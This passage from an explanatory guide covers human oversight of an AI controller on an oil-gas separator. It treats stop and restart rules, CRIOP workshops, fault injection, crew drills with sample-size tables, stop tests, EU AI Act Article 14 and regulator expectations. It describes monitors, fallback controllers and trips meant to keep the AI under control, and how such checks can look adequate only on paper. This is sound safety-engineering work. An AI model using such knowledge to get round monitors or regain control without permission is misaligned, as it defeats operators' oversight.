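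An abrupt stop can also cause harm by leaving a task half finished. For example, the agent may have cancelled an old order for a safety valve but not yet placed the new one. Software can group such steps so that they take effect together or not at all, but this is harder when the steps involve different companies' systems.

An agent that acts every 2 seconds can complete 180 actions in the 6 minutes a person might need to respond. If the systems hold irreversible actions for 10 minutes before carrying them out, the person can cancel any still in the queue. A hold does not help if nobody notices the problem in time, as in the Australian portal case.

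### Deciding when the AI may return

Operators should be able to stop the AI easily, but restarting it should require more evidence and authority. If a noisy reading briefly triggers the fallback controller, the operator can return control to the AI once the level has settled. After a trip, an unexplained failure or a third switch to the fallback in one day, a safety engineer who is not responsible for production should also have to agree to the restart.

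The people deciding whether to restart may lack important facts. According to interview notes in the investigation published by Cruise, one remote operator saw the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and another saw the car pulling over. Staff nevertheless classified the collision as minor at first. The first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the collision.

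Cruise kept its driverless fleet running after the October collision, a decision Koopman criticises. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused the rest of its driverless operations two days later. It developed an update that would have kept the car stationary in the collision, and installed it first on test cars with human supervisors. It planned to update the driverless cars before they resumed service. Starting with supervised cars was sensible, although the pause came more than three weeks after the collision.

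Before the separator's AI returns after a serious failure, engineers should:

- interview the people who saw the failure
- find the cause, or exclude the conditions in which it could recur
- replay the failure in a simulator with the corrected AI and monitor
- check the sensors and valves, and reset the trip.

The AI could then run for two weeks at inflows below 30 cubic metres an hour, and the fallback controller would take over above that. Johnsen and Park recommend reducing safety-critical activities at night and during shift changes, so the restart should happen during a day shift. Until then, the fallback controller can keep the separator producing if the equipment is sound.

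Two weeks without a failure are weak evidence that the AI is safe. By the 3/p rule, they rule out only failure rates higher than about one every five days. The earlier example assumed one loss of control a year, so the simulator tests have to provide most of the evidence. The owner should also lift the restrictions one at a time, so that engineers can tell which change came before any new problem.

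## Testing the complete arrangement and judging it acceptable

The separator's alarm, operator and inlet valve can each pass a separate test and still fail together. In the slow failure, the alarm, a typical response and the valve together take 13 of the 20 minutes before the vessel overfills. The separate tests were accurate but did not include the queue of ten other alarms described earlier, which raises the total to 23 minutes.

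Testing the monitor and the operator separately doesn't show how often both fail on the same demand, because their failures can share a cause. Suppose the separator's monitor and operator each fail in 1 demand out of 10. If they failed independently, both would fail in 1 out of 100. If half of each one's failures come from the same stuck sensor, both fail in about 1 out of 19. Separate tests would give a failure rate of 1 in 10 for each of them in either case.

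It makes sense to test the whole arrangement in this order, because faults found on paper are the cheapest to correct:

1. Desk analysis: operators and engineers talk through scenarios.
2. Fault injection: engineers feed faults into the real software, connected to a simulated vessel.
3. Crew trials: real shift crews face the same faults in a simulator.
4. Stop tests: operators use the stop and the override on the actual valves.
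5. Retests: the owner repeats the relevant tests at intervals and after changes.

### How a CRIOP analysis works

CRIOP, short for crisis intervention and operability analysis, is a method for the first step. It dates from 1990, and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes it. Johnsen, Thieme and colleagues describe the current edition in *CRIOP* (2025), which covers control rooms, crane cabins, ship bridges and remote operations centres. They recommend an analysis during conceptual design, another during detailed design and a third after a year of operation. In their illustration of how early analysis saves money, a change that costs $10 to $100 in the analysis phase costs $10,000 to $100,000 once the plant is running.

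The group needs a facilitator who knows human factors, preferably a neutral outsider, and a note-taker. It also includes two or three control room operators, an instrument engineer, a process engineer and a human-factors specialist. Someone should assess the operators' workload before the workshop. The suggested length is four days, two for checklists and two for scenarios.

The seven checklists contain 236 questions on general matters, control and safety systems, job organisation, layout, working environment, procedures, and training. "Yes" is always the desired answer. The group explains each "no" and names a person to deal with it. Teams fill in the lists before the workshop so that they can use it to concentrate on the problems.

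For the scenarios, the group draws a STEP diagram (sequentially timed events plotting). Each person or piece of equipment has a row, and time runs from left to right. Every box contains one event, and arrows connect causes to effects. For each event that involves an operator, the group then asks:

- Can the operator perceive the information?
- Can the operator understand what it means?
- Can the operator foresee what will happen next?
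- Can the operator carry out the action and check that it worked?

Fatigue, time pressure, poor procedures or a confusing screen may turn any of these into a weak point. The group also considers what else the operator might plausibly do, then checks which barriers exist and which are missing.

The 2025 edition has new questions on AI. Operators should be able to understand what the automation is doing and why, take over easily, and recover when it partly fails. Johnsen and colleagues add that operators should not normally override safety systems. An appendix by co-author Barry Kirwan has 50 more questions, based mainly on aviation. For example, at least one display should show the system's state from inputs that the AI has not filtered, and simulations should include an unexpected shutdown of the AI. Kirwan calls this guidance preliminary and advises reviewing it within one to two years.

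For remote operation, the owner has to state whether remote staff only give advice, also monitor the equipment, or control it. Other questions cover disturbances at several sites at once, responsibility for each connection, and whether people in different places have the same understanding of the situation. In one example scenario, an autonomous ferry loses its connection, completes the crossing, and waits at the dock until the connection returns or help arrives.

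### A short analysis of the separator

Johnsen and colleagues recommend scenarios in which several barriers fail, and suggest considering a missing operator or a peak in workload. In the following invented scenario, one of the two operators is absent and the AI fails during an alarm flood. Times are measured from when the outlet starts to close.

| Minute | Event | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | A power dip stops several pumps, freezes the inflow reading at a low value and shuts down the fallback controller | The fallback has no separate power supply |
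| −6 to 4 | Twenty alarms reach the remaining operator, who handles one a minute | Two operators could have kept up |
| 0 | The AI slowly closes the outlet, because it relies too heavily on the low inflow reading | The rule against closing the outlet at high inflow uses the same reading |
| 4 | The level alarm sounds at 60%, behind ten others | The alarm has no fixed place on the screen |
| 8.5 | The monitor rejects the AI, but the fallback does not respond | The alarm about this joins the same queue |
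| 14 | The operator reaches the level alarm | Only 3 minutes remain in which closing the inlet still prevents overfilling |
| 14 | The trip closes the inlet at 85% | If the trip fails, the vessel overfills at minute 20 |

With the response times assumed earlier, only about 1 operator in 8 would act within those 3 minutes. The group could recommend a separate power supply for the fallback and a fixed place at the top of the screen for the level alarm. It could also require the fallback to control the outlet whenever only one operator is on duty, so that an AI error cannot add to the workload.

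Each recommendation needs a test. For example, the instrument engineer could switch off the AI's power and check that the fallback still opens the outlet. The discussion alone cannot establish how often an operator would find the alarm in time.

### Injecting faults

Engineers next run the real AI, monitor, fallback and alarm system against a simulated vessel and deliberately introduce faults. The table lists some invented examples of these tests.

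| Injected fault | Response that passes |
|---|---|
| The level reading freezes at 50% while the inflow changes | The input check rejects the reading and raises an alarm |
| The AI commands the outlet to close at full inflow | The command rule rejects this within a second |
| The AI's program freezes | The fallback takes over after three missed signals |
| The outlet valve jams almost shut | The level alarm sounds at 60%, and the trip closes the inlet at 85% |
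| The monitor stops working | An alarm reports it, and the trip still works |
| The power dips while 20 alarms arrive | The fallback keeps running, and the level alarm stays visible |

Engineers should introduce a simulated fault where it would arise in reality. If they type in a high-level alarm instead of raising the simulated level, they test only the screen. Boeing's simulator test for the 737 MAX had the same weakness.

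Testing each fault once is not enough if the AI can respond differently to identical inputs. An arrangement that fails in 10% of runs has a 90% chance of passing a single run. With 29 runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 95%.

Testing combinations of faults greatly increases the work. Twelve faults form 66 pairs, and testing each pair at four inflow rates takes 264 tests before any repeats. Engineers should start with faults that share a cause, such as everything on one power supply. Johnsen and colleagues warn against relying too much on simulation. A simulator contains only the situations that somebody thought of or recorded. Cruise's testing, for example, did not reveal that its cars could fail to recognise articulated buses, which are common in San Francisco.

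### Trials with real crews

The trial crews should be the people who will run the separator, using their usual screens and procedures. Trainers and designers know too much about the faults to take their place. Some trials should take place at night with the smallest crew the owner allows, and all should include the other work an operator would have at the time.

A trial passes if the equipment reaches a safe state before the deadline and stays there. Observers should also record when the operator noticed the problem, what they thought was wrong, and which other important alarms went unanswered. A crew that brings the separator to a safe state but misses a gas alarm has not shown that staffing is sufficient.

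### How many drills a claim needs

By the sample-size formula used earlier, timely and correct responses in 29 out of 29 drills support an operator failure probability below 0.1 at 95% confidence. If there is even one failure, 29 drills are not enough to support that claim. The table shows how many drills the owner needs when the plan allows for failures from the start.

| Claimed failure probability | No failures | At most one | At most two |
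|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 drills | 22 | 30 |
| Below 0.1 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Below 0.05 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| Below 0.01 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The shortest plan is also the most likely to reject good operators. Operators with a true failure probability of 0.02 have a 56% chance of completing 29 drills without a failure, a 77% chance of passing the 46-drill plan and an 88% chance of passing the 61-drill plan.

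The owner has to choose a plan before the first drill. If the owner could extend a series of 29 drills to 46 after one failure, operators who fail 1 time in 10 would pass about 7% of the time instead of at most 5%. If the owner changes the alarm or the procedure after a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier drills tested a different arrangement.

A small plant may not have enough operators. Five operators give only five first attempts at a scenario, and five successes support only a failure probability below 45%. The owner could invite operators from similar plants or give each of the five operators six different scenarios. The second option gives 30 drills, but they are not fully independent, and the result is an average over the scenarios, which could hide the fact that operators handle a jammed valve every time but fail whenever a sensor sticks.

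### Why announced drills flatter the result

An operator who expects a drill is already watching the level and suspects the AI. The owner may also have made sure that nobody is absent and no maintenance is under way. If this saves 3 minutes in noticing and diagnosing the problem, the share of late responses falls from about 10% to 5% under the response times assumed earlier. The chance of 29 timely responses in a row rises from 5% to 23%, although the operators are no faster in a real emergency.

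Completely unannounced drills are hard to arrange, because false alarms on the real separator are dangerous and anyone in a simulator expects something to happen. Running long simulator sessions in which the fault comes at an unpredictable time, or not at all, partly solves this. If each session lasts four hours and half contain no fault, 29 drills take 58 sessions and 232 hours of simulator time. Even then, operators are probably more alert than on an ordinary night shift, so the owner should assume the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

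### Stop tests on the real equipment

A simulator uses assumed valve times, so the owner also has to measure the actual ones. The operator closes the inlet while the AI's program is frozen, at moderate inflow, with the trip in service and a second person watching the level. Engineers record the time from when the operator presses the button until the level stops rising. They repeat the test from every place that has a stop button and with the main power supply off.

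The test must check the valve itself as well as the screen. Johnsen and colleagues recall that operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did not realise a relief valve was stuck open because the indicator showed only the command sent to the valve. Engineers should also restart the AI's program after the stop, to confirm that it cannot regain control of the outlet without permission.

If the separator's level keeps rising for 5 minutes instead of the assumed 3, the operator loses 2 minutes, which raises late responses to about 16%, as calculated earlier. The arrangement then no longer meets the target of 0.1, even if the valve meets its supplier's specification.

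### When to test again

The type of change determines which tests to repeat. Retraining the AI requires repeating the fault injection tests, a slower valve requires a new stop test, and a smaller crew requires new crew trials. A change to the alarm system usually requires both fault injection and crew trials. Tests of unchanged parts can remain valid if engineers can show that the change does not affect them.

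Some tests also need to be repeated on a fixed schedule, because operators leave, skills fade and valves stick even if nobody changes the design. The owner could test the stop every year and put each crew through a few unpredictable faults every six months. A few drills can reveal a serious decline, but they are not enough to re-establish a claim that originally needed 29 drills.

### The EU AI Act

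The EU's AI Act is binding law for high-risk AI systems. Its human oversight rules are in the European Commission's *Article 14* (text consolidated as of 27 July 2026). The right-hand column lists suggested ways for the separator's owner to test each clause.

| Clause | Requirement | Test on the separator |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system in use, with suitable interface tools | Crew trials with the real screens |
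| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse | A crew leaves the AI on above its inflow limit |
| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | A list shows who supplies each alarm, stop and training course |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers understand the system's abilities and limits and can detect anomalies | Operators face injected faults |
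| 14(4)(b) | They remain aware of automation bias | Operators review advice with planted errors |
| 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Operators explain what a forecast or warning light means |
| 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An operator takes over the outlet during a wrong command |
| 14(4)(e) | They can intervene or stop the system in a safe state | The stop works with the AI's program frozen |
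| 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, two people verify each match separately, with some exceptions | Not applicable |

Article 14 specifies no response time or failure rate. A provider could enable a person to stop the AI by fitting a stop button, without ever measuring whether anyone presses it in time. Clause 14(4)(b) is an especially weak safeguard because people who know about automation bias can still follow wrong advice, as the trial with AI-trained physicians showed. Article 14 does not ban large language models in safety-critical situations, although Kirwan's appendix to CRIOP claims that the Act does.

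In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the AI, to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with training and authority, and monitor the system. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for tracking performance, since one of the control charts described earlier took an average of 12 months to signal a rise in errors from 2% to 3%.

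A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that need an assessment under EU product-safety law. The Annex III uses include safety components in gas and electricity supply.

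Owners should establish early whether their AI counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who work for Havtil, expect AI in the offshore industry to count as high-risk because they regard energy production as critical infrastructure under the Act. It is less clear whether this applies to AI on the separator, because the separator processes oil and gas before supply and a conventional trip protects the vessel.

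### What Havtil and nuclear regulators expect

Norway's Facilities Regulations are already binding, whether or not a system counts as AI. Lootz and colleagues quote section 9, which requires companies to set criteria for developing, testing and using new technology. The criteria must be "representative of the relevant conditions of use", and tests must show that the technology can meet the safety requirements. For the separator, tests in steady flow with a full crew would not represent an alarm flood with one operator absent.

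Havtil also expects companies to assess people, technology and organisation together, to take ownership of the risk, and to involve and train employees. Its audits found projects that fell short, with user representatives sometimes joining late or concentrating on normal operation. Some developers did not know they had to qualify new technology before use, although Lootz and colleagues also met developers who knew a lot about major accidents.

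Havtil's regulations refer to industry standards, and a company that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least as good. In December 2024, Markussen and colleagues found no standard or guideline written specifically for safe AI in the petroleum industry. They recommend that companies write one together, but their report is advice to the regulator and creates no duties.

Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publish guidance for reviewing nuclear plant control rooms. Some of CRIOP's questions on screens and alarms come from one of these documents, NUREG-0700. Another, NUREG-0711, describes integrated system validation, in which representative crews handle normal and emergency scenarios in a realistic simulator. The crew and the equipment have to pass together, and this principle applies equally to AI. Both documents are guidance, so an applicant may propose another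 method.

### Guidance and unfinished standards

AESIA's non-binding guideline dates from December 2025, before the Omnibus, and AESIA planned to update it afterwards. For clause 14(4)(b), it recommends a "forced error" mode that tests whether users trust the AI too much, much like planting errors in maintenance advice. It also recommends assessing people after training and makes the deployer responsible for acceptance tests. These measures are sensible, but an owner still has to decide how many missed errors are acceptable.

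The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA described it as under development in December 2025. Complying with a standard like this creates a legal presumption that a system meets the requirements the standard covers, but only after the standard is finished and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned specification on AI and functional safety, is also unfinished. Part 3 was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. A supplier who claims to follow either document should therefore state which version, and an assessor should check whether a newer one has appeared.

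### A table for the assessor

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Sign that it is only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| The trip works whatever the AI does | A test with the AI switched off, and a list of everything the two share | A diagram with two separate boxes |
| The monitor catches the AI's errors | The share of realistic errors it misses, measured in the whole system | One accuracy figure without the number of missed errors |
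| The fallback takes over in time | The recorded peak level in the fastest failure, with a slow valve | Tests that all start at a normal level |
| The operator has time to act | The slowest responses, compared with the time left after alarm and valve delays | An average response time |
| The operator fails in fewer than 1 in 10 demands | 29 clean drills, or another plan fixed beforehand | Announced drills, or a failed drill left out as "untypical" |
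| Alarms stay manageable | The count in the worst ten minutes, including the AI's alarms | A daily average |
| The staffing is sufficient | A trial of the worst credible case with the smallest permitted crew | A plan that assumes nobody is ever absent |
| The stop works | The measured time until the equipment is safe, with the AI frozen | A screen message that says "stopped" |
| The AI is as good as when it was approved | Recent audits of the version now in use | A certificate for an earlier version |
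| People oversee the AI effectively | A test result for each clause of Article 14(4) | The statement that a person is always in the loop |
| The owner has corrected the weak points | A named person, a date and a successful retest | Every action closed with "operators informed" |
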